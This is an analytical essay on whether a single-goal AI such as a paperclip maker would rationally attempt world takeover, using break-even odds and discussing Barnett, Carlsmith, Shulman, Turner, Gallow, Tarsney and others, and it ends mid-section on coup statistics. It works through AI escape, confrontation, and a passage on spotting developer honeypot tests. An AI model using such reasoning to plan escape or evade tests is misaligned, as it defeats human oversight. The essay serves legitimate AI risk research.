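# Why attempting world takeover is often not utility-maximising, even for an agent with a single goal

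## The choice between attempting takeover and not attempting it

A single-goal agent ranks outcomes by one thing. The standard example is the paperclip maker, an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) that cares only about the number of paperclips ever made. It tries to survive only because it can't make paperclips once it stops running, and it obeys the law only where breaking it would mean fewer paperclips. Writers on AI risk like the example because such an agent lacks the ordinary reasons people have for leaving each other's property alone. Since it has no conscience, if even this agent would often do worse by trying to seize the world than by leaving others in control, the reason must be what it can expect to gain from the attempt.

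In the standard account from decision theory, the study of rational choice, an agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility (the value) of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a plan has a one in four chance of yielding a million paperclips and otherwise yields none. If every paperclip counts the same, the plan has an expected utility of 250,000 paperclips, so the agent will choose a guaranteed 300,000 instead, even though no other option could yield a million.

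The classic worry about such agents is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so an agent capable of taking power will take it. A paperclip maker in control of the world could turn all its steel and energy into paperclips, and nobody could switch it off. A machine with a different aim, such as proving theorems, would gain from the same control. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gave an early form of the argument, claiming that advanced AI systems of any design will have a drive to acquire resources unless their designers counteract it. The underlying thesis, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that some means, such as power and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. The page *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers, nearly all of whom need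 fuel wherever they are going. It attributes the danger to the machine's indifference to people, not to malice. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, calls the resulting argument the Problem of Power-Seeking.

In January 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett objected to the last step, from "power would help" to "the agent will take it". A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* quotes Barnett's statement. Barnett says the agent can either try to take over the world and seize everyone's property, or work "within a system of compromise, trade, and law", get very rich, and buy its paperclips. He argues that the choice depends on whether the benefits of attempting a takeover, minus the costs, exceed what the agent would get by staying within the system. An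 agent that could easily take over might therefore still do better by not trying.

Barnett defended the distinction in the discussion below Carlsmith's essay. Another commenter thought that his costs were already part of the usual assumption that some future AI could take over easily and with near-certain success. Barnett replied that a takeover can be easy and still irrational: an AI might work out that ruling the world would leave it one paperclip worse off, all things counted, and so decline. He added that as takeover gets easier, its advantage over compromise may shrink too. There is something to this. An agent strong enough to win without effort is also strong enough to get good terms without fighting. (Whether it would be content with good terms is another matter, and depends on how much is left over for it to take.)

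A takeover attempt is a plan that an agent chooses in order to gain control over the world against the will of those who now hold it. Carlsmith similarly counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses its plan at least partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover, so an agent that gains power by accident has not made an attempt. The best peaceful alternative is the option the agent ranks highest among those that involve no takeover attempt. This rarely means doing nothing. In Barnett's example, the AI argues for the right to own its labour, sells its services, and spends the proceeds on a gigantic number of paperclips.

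An AI that acts peacefully can still harm people. Barnett concedes that his argument does not cover a lawful takeover in which people hand over control bit by bit. A commenter gave him an example in which AIs lobby to legalise the heat pollution of self-replicating factories, which then spread across the ocean floor and boil the seas. Barnett called the version with bribery violent and unlawful, and the commenter replied that the AIs could use legal lobbying instead. Comparing attempting takeover with not attempting it cannot show how people would fare in such a case, because the comparison only ranks options by their value to the agent.

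### Break-even odds

Four quantities decide which option is better for the agent. Let S be the value of a successful attempt, net of whatever the attempt costs; F the value of a failed attempt; B the value of the best peaceful alternative; and q the probability that the attempt succeeds. The expected utility of the attempt is

qS + (1 − q)F

and the agent does better to attempt takeover only if this exceeds B. Subtracting F from both sides gives q(S − F) > B − F. Success is better for the agent than failure, so S − F is positive, and dividing by it gives the test:

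q > (B − F) / (S − F)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability of success, at which the attempt and the best peaceful alternative have equal expected utility. The agent should attempt takeover only if its probability of success is higher than this.

Suppose the agent could make 100 units of paperclips if it won the whole world intact, and 40 through peaceful trade. If a takeover attempt failed, the agent would be shut down and make none, so F = 0. Attempting takeover then breaks even at a 40/100, or 40%, chance of success. An agent with a one-in-three chance should trade, even though winning would give it two and a half times as many paperclips as trading.

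Now suppose the fighting wrecks factories and power stations, so the world the agent wins yields only 60 units. The break-even odds rise to 40/60, or 67%. An agent with a 50% chance of winning would have attacked for the intact prize, but now does better by not attacking. Or suppose the prize is intact, but people will let the agent make only 5 units if it stays peaceful. The break-even odds fall to 5%, so even an attempt that will probably fail can be worth making.

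| Case | S | F | B | Break-even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact prize, decent alternative | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| Fighting damages the prize | 60 | 0 | 40 | 67% |
| Poor alternative | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| Failure costs only half of what peace would have brought | 100 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| The attempt uses up 10 units, win or lose | 90 | −10 | 40 | 50% |
| Victory brings less than peace | 35 | 0 | 40 | none high enough |

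The formula gives 114% in the last row, but a probability can't exceed 100%. This is Barnett's easy but irrational takeover. Whenever S is below B, even by one paperclip, an agent should not attempt takeover even if it is certain to win. The row with the 10 units shows why it matters whether a loss depends on winning. Damage to what the agent would seize lowers only S, because it hurts the agent only if it wins. Weapons and preparations use up steel whether it wins or not, so they lower both S and F.

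The ratio measures where the peaceful alternative lies on a line from failure at the bottom to success at the top. The break-even odds are its height as a fraction of the whole line. Adding 1,000 to S, F and B, or doubling all three, doesn't change the ratio, and it shouldn't, because a utility scale has no natural zero or unit. The claim that "world domination is worth vastly more than anything else" is therefore a claim about the height of the peaceful alternative on this line, and defending it requires comparing that alternative with failure as well as with success.

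The letters stand for utilities, not amounts of resources. An agent that values every paperclip equally, and can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate, values 40% of the resources at 40% of the value of having them all. An agent that would be almost as happy with 40% as with everything needs better odds before it attempts takeover. An extreme case, which Carlsmith takes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure of its paperclip, and a failed takeover would mean the paperclip's destruction. Then S is at most 1, B is 0.999 and F is 0, so a takeover must be at least 99.9% likely to succeed to be worth attempting. Carlsmith remarks that even a 1% risk of failure would make takeover much less attractive,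 and on these numbers that risk rules it out.

The row with the poor alternative is the worrying one, and it may describe the default. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers a misaligned AI, meaning one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, that wants paperclips. If it starts making them openly, its developers will soon modify it or shut it down. Good behaviour therefore earns it almost nothing, and it has little to lose by rebelling: B is barely above F, and the break-even odds are close to zero. The paper's remedy is to raise B by paying the AI to cooperate. The payment must make B larger than F + q(S − F). For an AI that gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe and values each further unit of resources as much as the last, *Risk-Averse AIs* calculates that the payment must be more than half the universe. The AI might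 reasonably doubt that anyone would hand over that much.

Even a small risk of shutdown can sharply reduce B. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns the same reward at each time step for as long as it runs. The AI multiplies each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it must wait. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no risk of shutdown, cooperation is worth 100 steps' reward to the AI. If people shut it down with a probability of 1% at each step, cooperation is worth about 50. Confronting people removes that risk and is worth 99, minus whatever the AI loses in the confrontation, so confrontation is better for the AI if that loss is below about 49. With no risk of shutdown, cooperation would always be better, since 99 is less than 100.

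Saklakov concludes that a capable and far-sighted AI will by default choose confrontation unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. A good part of this conclusion rests on the model's assumption that the attempt always succeeds. If failure instead ended all reward, and the AI had to give up any reward needed for the attempt whether or not it succeeded, then even an attempt that required giving up nothing would need about a 51% chance of success to break even. One that required giving up 20 steps' reward would need about 71%. The model also has the AI gain only safety from takeover, because its reward per step does not increase afterwards. A paperclip maker would certainly count such an increase, which would make takeover more attractive.

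### Earlier statements of the comparison

The comparison is much older than Barnett's version. In 2010, Carl Shulman, then a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to Omohundro in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. The only available summary is a machine-written abstract in an online bibliography, which calls for some caution. According to that abstract, Shulman (2010) argued that the drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win, and so has less motive to fight. Whether it attacks depends mainly on the expected utility of cooperation (B) relative to that of successful aggression (S) and of failure (F).

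Shulman's own abstract for a conference talk the next year, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, fits that summary. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's.) The abstract begins with two easy cases. If people securely control the resources an AI wants, it will comply with their requests whatever its goal, since compliance is the only way to get those resources. If the AI is powerful enough, it can seize them. Shulman focused on the cases in between, where the AI is seriously unsure of winning a conflict, and argued that most such AIs would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless they thought victory very likely.

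In the 2011 talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, which MIRI (2014) lists as joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon described a young AGI in a box deciding whether to escape. If it tries, it expects an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates instead, it gets a reward, which Salamon's slide showed as a lollipop. With shutdown valued at 0 and the universe at 100, trying to escape has an expected utility of 80, so the reward must be worth more than 80 to keep the AGI in the box. A lollipop would be worth far less than that to an AGI that values resources in proportion to their amount. But Salamon and Shulman thought that an AGI would not value resources this way under many goals, because a small but certain share of the universe would already satisfy most of what it wants.

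Salamon also noted that the peaceful alternative is risky because people may break their promises, which limits what offers can achieve. Let h be the probability that people keep their promise and R the value of the reward if they do, with a broken promise and a failed escape both worth 0. Then B = hR, and the break-even odds are hR/S. If the reward is worth no more than the universe itself, R/S is at most 1, so the break-even odds cannot exceed h. An AGI that thinks it is more likely to escape than to receive a promised reward will therefore refuse any reward people can promise. Salamon expressed the same limit in terms of power, noting that the AI may become so strong that its odds of escape exceed the odds of people keeping their promise, at which point no trade is possible.

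### Carlsmith's five factors

Carlsmith divides the agent's incentives into five factors, which map easily onto the formula. Non-takeover satisfaction, B, is how much the agent values its best peaceful alternative. Ambition is how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover, leaving aside how it got there. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do in the cases where it wins. S is ambition minus inhibition. Success probability, q, is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. Failed-takeover aversion is how bad the agent finds the worlds in which it tries and fails, so a stronger aversion means a lower F.

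Carlsmith admits that the split between ambition and inhibition is awkward, and lets readers who dislike it merge the two. He keeps them apart because an AI might hold to something like a rule against lying or killing, and such a rule could stop it even when it stands to gain a lot. The paperclip maker has no such inhibitions. It objects to a lie only if lying would mean fewer paperclips, and to seeking power only insofar as this uses resources, such as steel for weapons, that could have become paperclips. A pure single-goal agent is therefore a hard case for anyone who argues that attempting takeover is often a bad choice. It lacks one of the five restraints, so the argument has to rest on the other factors.

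The factors matter only for an agent that can make and carry out plans, considers a takeover plan at all, and cares about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. The paperclip maker has these features by stipulation. Carlsmith also assumes that the agent's beliefs about its chances are at least decently accurate. This assumption matters because the test identifies the option that is best by the agent's own estimates, even if those estimates are wrong. An agent that believes it has a 90% chance of success, but really has 10%, will attempt takeover when the break-even odds are 40%, which is a mistake by its own standard.

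Carlsmith's 2025 restatement, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, widens the comparison to include lesser bids for power, such as escaping from the developers' servers. The agent now chooses between its best "rogue" option and its best non-rogue option. Success at the rogue option consists of a pay-out (the power gained and the circumstances in which the agent must use it) and a path (what the agent has to do to get that power). Ambition is the agent's attitude to the pay-out, and inhibition is its attitude to the path.

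Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has roughly a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have lied and stolen, and she must go on the run, move to a new country, change her name and cut off contact with her old life. If she fails, she may simply not get into the system, or the police may come for her. If she doesn't try, she can keep doing her job.

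Carlsmith attaches no utilities to these outcomes, but suppose prison is worth 0 to her, her present life 60, and a fugitive's life with the money, less her remorse, 80. If every failure means prison, her break-even odds are 60/80, or 75%, so at even odds she should not steal. If half of the failures go unnoticed and leave her life as it was, the expected utility of failure, F, is the average of 0 and 60, which is 30. The break-even odds drop to 30/50, or 60%, and she still should not steal. But if she hates her job and her present life is worth only 30, F is 15, the break-even odds are 15/65, or 23%, and she should steal. Her odds of success and the $10 million are the same in all three cases. Her decision changed because her present life was worth less to her, which anyone trying to predict a theft from the size of the sum would have missed.

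The example also shows that S and F are averages. Failure can mean anything from an embarrassing error message to a prison sentence, and success may leave the agent with more or less than it hoped for. Carlsmith notes that the line between success and failure can blur, and that he does not treat real AI systems as strict maximisers of expected utility. The framework only requires that an agent gives more weight to likelier outcomes, and that its attitudes to the pay-out, the path and the failures can be considered more or less separately.

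### What each argument changes in the comparison

There are four main arguments that takeover is often a bad choice for a single-goal agent. They concern low odds of success, destruction, discounting and dependence, and each affects different terms in the inequality.

The argument from low odds implies a lower q, Carlsmith's success probability, but doesn't change the break-even odds. A lower q also makes failed-takeover aversion matter more, because failure is weighted by 1 − q. If people add a penalty that lowers F, the utility of a failed takeover, by 100 units, the attempt loses one unit of expected utility at 99% odds of success and 50 units at even odds.

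Destruction during a takeover lowers S, the value to the agent of succeeding. Carlsmith contrasts being handed the keys to a flourishing kingdom with having to reduce the kingdom to a nuclear wasteland in order to rule it, and argues that the agent has to want the kind of takeover actually available to it. The prospect of conflict may also raise B, the value of not attempting takeover, because if both sides would lose by fighting, the other side has a reason to offer the agent something for not starting.

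Discounting reduces the value of later outcomes, so it weakens the case for takeover only if the benefits of takeover arrive later than those of peace. If a long war and rebuilding halve the present value of victory from 100 to 50, while trade is still worth 40 and failure is worth 0, the break-even odds of success rise from 40% to 80%. But if all the outcomes arrive at the same distant date, discounting shrinks S, F and B by the same proportion and the break-even odds don't change.

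The agent's dependence on others can change every term except F. If it needs people or other AI systems to run mines and repair machines, a takeover that kills or alienates them lowers S, while trade with them raises B. Other AI systems may also resist, as Barnett expects, which would lower q. An agent that recruits them as allies raises q but has to share the gains with systems that have different goals, which Carlsmith counts as a reduction in the prize.

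These arguments can together make peace the better option even when none of them does so alone. If an agent values successful takeover at S = 100, failure at F = 0 and peace at B = 40, and its chance of success is q = 50%, the attempt is worth 50 and beats peace. Lowering either q to 45% or S to 90 reduces the attempt's value to 45, which is still more than 40, and raising B to 42 on its own leaves the attempt ahead by 8. With all three changes, the attempt is worth 40.5 and peace is worth 42, so the agent should not attempt takeover. But if people then announce that they will tolerate hardly any paperclips, so that B falls to 5, the attempt becomes by far the agent's best option, even though it is still worth only 40.5.

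## Why the usefulness of power does not settle the choice

That power would help a paperclip maker is only the first step towards the prediction that it will attempt takeover. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Controlling the world would help the agent to make paperclips.
2. So the agent will seek power.
3. It will seek so much power that people permanently lose control of their future.
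4. It will do this by an attempt against their will, and not by trade, persuasion or patience.

Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* gives the standard statement of instrumental convergence, which covers the first two steps. Bostrom claims that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Carlsmith and others have added power.

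In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) divides Bostrom's sentence into a claim about usefulness, which he calls Goal Realization, and a claim about behaviour, which he calls Goal Pursuit. An argument for catastrophe also needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue these things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total control over everyone else. Thorstad doesn't separate the fourth step, but a prediction of takeover attempts needs it, because an agent might come to own most of the world's steel by selling things, without attempting a takeover.

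Goal Realization is close to trivial. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* points out that it is a tautology on some definitions of power. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and at no cost, then power is useful by definition, but birthday candles that cost nothing are useful too.

### From useful to worth pursuing

Thorstad uses bank robbery to show that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is a good reason to doubt Goal Pursuit as a claim about agents in general, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maker, which has no other values to weigh against making paperclips.

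In Gallow's comparison, being a billionaire might well serve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. Both reasons also apply to an agent without moral scruples. A paperclip maker that spends ten years building weapons gives up the paperclips it could have made in that time, and paperclips are all it values. Gallow concludes that whether a pursuit is rational depends on what the agent would gain and give up, the odds of success, the consequences of failure and the alternatives, which are the quantities in the formula for break-even odds.

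A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and that number need not be higher when the agent owns more. The paperclip maker's utility function counts paperclips, so steel that the agent never turns into paperclips adds nothing. Acquiring resources raises its utility only if it can make more paperclips from them than it gives up to get them. Suppose the agent could seize a mine with enough ore for 30 units of paperclips, but the seizure would use up machines and metal that could have made 35 units. Seizing the mine would leave the agent 5 units worse off, even though owning it would be useful.

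Some goals give an agent even less reason to acquire resources. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to develop advanced technology or hoard materials would delay the milk, so it would be irrational given the agent's goal.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that gaining power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for us, so it would be more willing to accept them. He replies that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that the downsides are small means assuming something about the agent's desires. That reply is fair when we don't know the desires, but it is weaker when we know that the agent wants paperclips. We can then measure the downsides in paperclips, and a cleverer agent may well be able to build its weapons from less steel. But greater intelligence doesn't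 make every downside small, because the agent still gives up whatever it would have got by leaving people alone.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. In Thorstad's simplified version of their model, an agent moves among a finite set of states, like squares on a board. At each time step it moves to a state within reach and collects that state's reward, with later rewards discounted. A policy is a rule for where to go from each state, and an optimal policy collects the largest discounted total. Turner and colleagues take an assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many shufflings favour each choice, so they don't have to assume that the agent has any particular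 rewards.

Suppose an agent can enter either a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a room with two states, A and B, between which it can move freely. The agent is patient, so only the reward where it finally settles matters. Rewards of 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways. Shutting down is optimal in the two arrangements where shutdown gets the 5, and entering the room is optimal in the other four. If the room had nine states and all ten rewards were different, shutting down would be optimal in only a tenth of the arrangements.

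Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the largest discounted total the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward of s itself. They subtract R(s) because power concerns the future. They take the average over the rewards the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, if all six shufflings are equally likely, being in the room has a power of 4, the average of the better of its two rewards. Being shut down has a power of about 2.3, the average of a single reward.

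The general results follow the same pattern. If the futures open to the agent from one state include a relabelled copy of all the futures open from another, then at least as many shufflings give the first state more power as give it less. If two choices lead into separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, and one region contains a copy of the other, then at least as many shufflings favour entering the larger region as the smaller one. This holds for every discount factor. Shutdown offers only one future, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

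Thorstad gives three reasons why this does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. First, the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would make an agent harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower people, but it doesn't follow that the agent will try. Second, power in the theorem's sense means being well placed to get whatever you want, and an agent might want to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Third, it isn't obvious that disempowering people keeps options open. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that it might close some off by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

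He also argues that if the counting argument worked, we could easily remove the danger by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states (counting sheep, say) that the agent can wander through but never leave. In the example above, with 20 states in Dreamland, two in the room and 22 different rewards, the best state lies in Dreamland in 20 of every 22 shufflings, or 91%. By the same counting, most agents would choose Dreamland. If they really would, we could make them safe by teaching them about it. But they might not, because a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much like being shut down. For the paperclip maker, for example, none of the 20 states contains a paperclip. In that case, counting states was also a poor guide to what agents would do about shutdown.

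Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. An agent that assigns 5 to shutdown, 2 to A and 0 to B will shut itself down, even though four of the six shufflings rank A or B highest. The other shufflings matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had these values reversed. If blackmailing and murdering her are added as options, most shufflings would have him commit a crime, but the added options don't make him any more likely to be a criminal.

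That objection has force against predictions about AI systems that learn their values from reasonably good training. It doesn't apply to the paperclip maker, because we have stipulated its values, and by those values shutdown is bad because it stops production. But for the same reason, the theorem adds little to the case that a paperclip maker will attempt takeover. We can tell that this agent would like to stay running without counting other reward functions, but we still need to know what it would risk by attempting takeover. In Thorstad's version of the model, every move succeeds, so an agent never fails on its way to the larger region. An optimal policy also already accounts for every disadvantage the model includes, so if the agent would lose more than it gains from takeover, the optimal policy is to leave people alone.

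An older model comes closer to describing a paperclip maker. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. The agent prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to if it can get more utility from the resources elsewhere. A paperclip maker would treat a forest or a city the same way. But in the model, each region's next state depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there, so people whose region the agent drains can't retaliate by bombing its factories in another one.

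### Predicting an agent whose goal we don't know

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about what she wants. He takes this to mean that our estimate of how much she likes a world is the same for every possible world, that she is as likely to like a world more than we estimate as to like it less by the same amount, and that learning how much she likes one world gives us no evidence about the others. He proves that in any one-off decision Sia is then as likely to prefer one option to another as the other way round. For example, she is as likely to prefer carrying on calculating pi as she is to prefer taking a break to repurpose humanity's atoms.

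Gallow does find that, under some further assumptions, Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He shows that the last bias differs from a preference for survival, because it can favour risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so other things being equal, a Sia with random desires who plans ahead and sticks to her plan will probably play the first round.

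Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set Gallow's argument aside because it mostly concerns one-off decisions, whereas they expect the dangerous cases to involve a series of decisions. This is a fair objection, because people usually acquire power to use it later, and a model with only one decision leaves out most of the reason for wanting it.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works with series of decisions from the start. He represents them as a tree whose branches end in final outcomes. A lottery is a probability for each of these outcomes, and an agent has more power the wider the range of lotteries it can bring about. Someone who can either toss a coin for tea or coffee or simply choose tea has more power than someone who can only toss the coin. Tarsney then asks what a random agent would do. This is an agent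 that maximises expected utility and gets its utilities from a random draw. The draw favours no outcome in advance, could produce any ranking, and almost surely doesn't leave the agent indifferent between all outcomes. The result depends on what counts as a wider range:

| Option X gives more power than option Y in that | A random agent choosing between them |
| --- | --- |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | is more likely to choose X, but not certain to |
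| X extends Y's range in every direction | is almost certain to choose X |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X extends Y's range in every direction once we relabel the outcomes | is more likely to choose X, but not certain to |

Tarsney takes this as partial support for Bostrom. Survival widens an agent's range of options, since a living agent can either do nothing, as a dead one does, or act. More money, energy or computing power may extend that range in every direction. Tarsney also shows that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain a position that is better in every direction.

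The risk an agent should accept to gain power depends on its utilities. Suppose the bad outcome is worth 0 to the agent, its present position 0.9 and the more powerful position 0.95. It should accept a risk of up to about 5%. An agent whose present position is worth only 0.2, with the other values unchanged, should accept a risk of up to about 79%. Both agents want the extra power, and the theorem covers both, but at a risk of 20% only the second should try to gain it.

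Real options are rarely easy to rank by power, because each one usually opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should rule out the disaster, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome should raise the probability of that outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. It therefore makes no sense to ask which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants.

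Peace and attempted takeover can easily be impossible to rank by power. Suppose peace lets an agent secure either of two outcomes for certain, while an attempt gives it a 90% chance of securing any outcome it likes and a 10% chance of being shut down. The attempt can guarantee only shutdown, and peace can't bring about most of the outcomes a winner could. Neither option's range of possibilities therefore contains the other's, even after relabelling the outcomes. If we know the agent's goal, we can still compare the two options, for example by expected paperclips, but that comparison doesn't use the ranking by power.

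Tarsney finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, so the finding doesn't extend to every highly capable agent. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected-utility maximiser would prefer anything else to having it. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But even agents with a good chance of gaining such power may not find it tempting if their prospects without it are already very good, or if seeking it would require large sacrifices. If future AI systems instead live in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing it is dangerous, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

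He adds that power in his sense need not come at anyone else's expense. If friends ordering pizza would all go along with any topping that one of them proposed, each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. A paperclip maker and people who want to use their steel for bridges are in such a contest to some extent, though they can still trade.

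### Extreme power or moderate power

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin thinks that anyone who uses probability to explain what it means to promote a goal should accept that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with another act, by making success more likely than the other act would. For example, cooking and eating people would promote almost any goal better than cooking and eating poison, but that is no reason to fear that someone will eat people unless they are short of other food.

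The same goes for resources. Trying to acquire extreme amounts rather than none promotes almost any goal, but an agent rarely has only these two options. Sharadin rejects the worrying claim that trying to acquire extreme amounts promotes almost any goal better than trying to acquire moderate amounts. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, a million dollars makes him no more likely to get it than one dollar does.

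The gum example does not apply to a paperclip maker, which can always use more steel. Sharadin has a further argument that covers such open-ended goals, and it matters more here. Even if it is better to have extreme resources than moderate ones, it may not be better to pursue them. Pursuing extreme resources is typically harder, needs more logistics, and can fail in ways that are more devastating than any failure to get a moderate amount. Sharadin uses himself as an example: he would happily have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not pursue them.

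Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise this as the point that disempowering humanity has expected downsides as well as benefits. They reply that developers have strong incentives to build AI systems with open-ended goals, and that extreme power would serve many such goals better than moderate power. An example of an open-ended goal is "maximise pleasure", which has no time limit, unlike "have fun tonight". They add that the benefits of disempowering humanity look very high, and that for a sufficiently superior AGI it should be easy and therefore have little downside. They describe the discussion as somewhat speculative, and claim only that the argument for takeover is credible.

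Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's point about open-ended goals answers the gum example, but not the distinction between having extreme resources and pursuing them, since Sharadin grants for the sake of argument that they are better to have. To answer that, they must also claim that takeover would be easy. If so, the attempt would avoid much of the effort and resources otherwise required, and most of the risk. That still leaves open what the AGI would have got from people without a fight, so their argument also depends on a large difference between getting everything and getting a negotiated share.

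They also suggest that an AGI might seek power alongside some more effective means to its goal. Drinking water may be the most important thing you can do to stay alive, but you look after your health in other ways too. This works for kinds of power that don't interfere with anything else. A paperclip maker can sell paperclips and put the profits into a second factory. It can't so easily attempt a takeover while trading, because if the attempt fails, its customers will stop trading with it and may shut it down.

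Power is almost certainly useful to a paperclip maker, but the agent will seek it only when it expects the extra paperclips to exceed the paperclips it gives up. A second factory easily meets that condition. The agent's goal alone doesn't imply that it will seek control of the world, or that it will use force to get it. That conclusion holds for an agent that is very likely to win, loses little by trying and can expect little from peace, but it fails for many others.

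Bostrom's 2012 paper contains the same condition. In a passage Sharadin quotes, Bostrom describes an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. He writes that its behaviour would turn sinister once it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate. More computers would be useful to it both before and after that point.

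## The odds of success, from poor to near-certain

A better chance of winning is the likeliest thing to turn Bostrom's pi calculator against people.

A plan to seize the world has to survive a lot of people trying to stop it. In the discussion below *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett lists some of the ways it could go wrong. Someone may expose the plan too early, or catch the agent trying to coordinate it with other AIs and people, and the agent may simply lose the war. Any one of these is enough to sink the plan. If a plan has five stages and the agent has an 80% chance of getting through each, it has only a 33% chance of getting through all five. (This assumes that the stages are independent. If the agent gets through the first one because the people guarding it are incompetent, it will probably find the others easier too.)

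The agent also gets few chances to try again. An inventor whose attempts each have a 10% chance of working will more likely than not succeed within seven attempts. An agent with the same odds per attempt has only a 10% chance overall if people will shut it down after its first failure.

The opportunity may also be a test. Developers can put what looks like an unguarded server or a forgotten password in front of an AI system to see what it does. They can run as many of these tests as they like, and the agent loses if it fails even one. Suppose that nine in ten apparent opportunities are tests, and that the agent would win 80% of the time if it took a real one. Its odds are then 8%. A clever agent can improve its odds by looking for signs of a test. Suppose it notices something odd in 90% of the tests, but also wrongly suspects 10% of the real opportunities. Out of 100 apparent opportunities,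 9 tests and 9 real ones will look fine to it, so when it sees nothing wrong its odds are half of 80%, or 40%. For an agent that values victory at 100, peace at 40 and failure at 0, that is the break-even point.

### What coups suggest

Nobody has ever taken over the world, so we have no direct record of how often such attempts succeed. The closest comparison with good data is the coup, in which a small group tries to take over one country. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, combined 14 earlier lists of coups, checked doubtful cases against historical news reports, and removed events such as popular protests and rebel offensives. Of the 457 attempts they counted, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from a third in Europe, which had only 12 attempts, to 56% in Asia.

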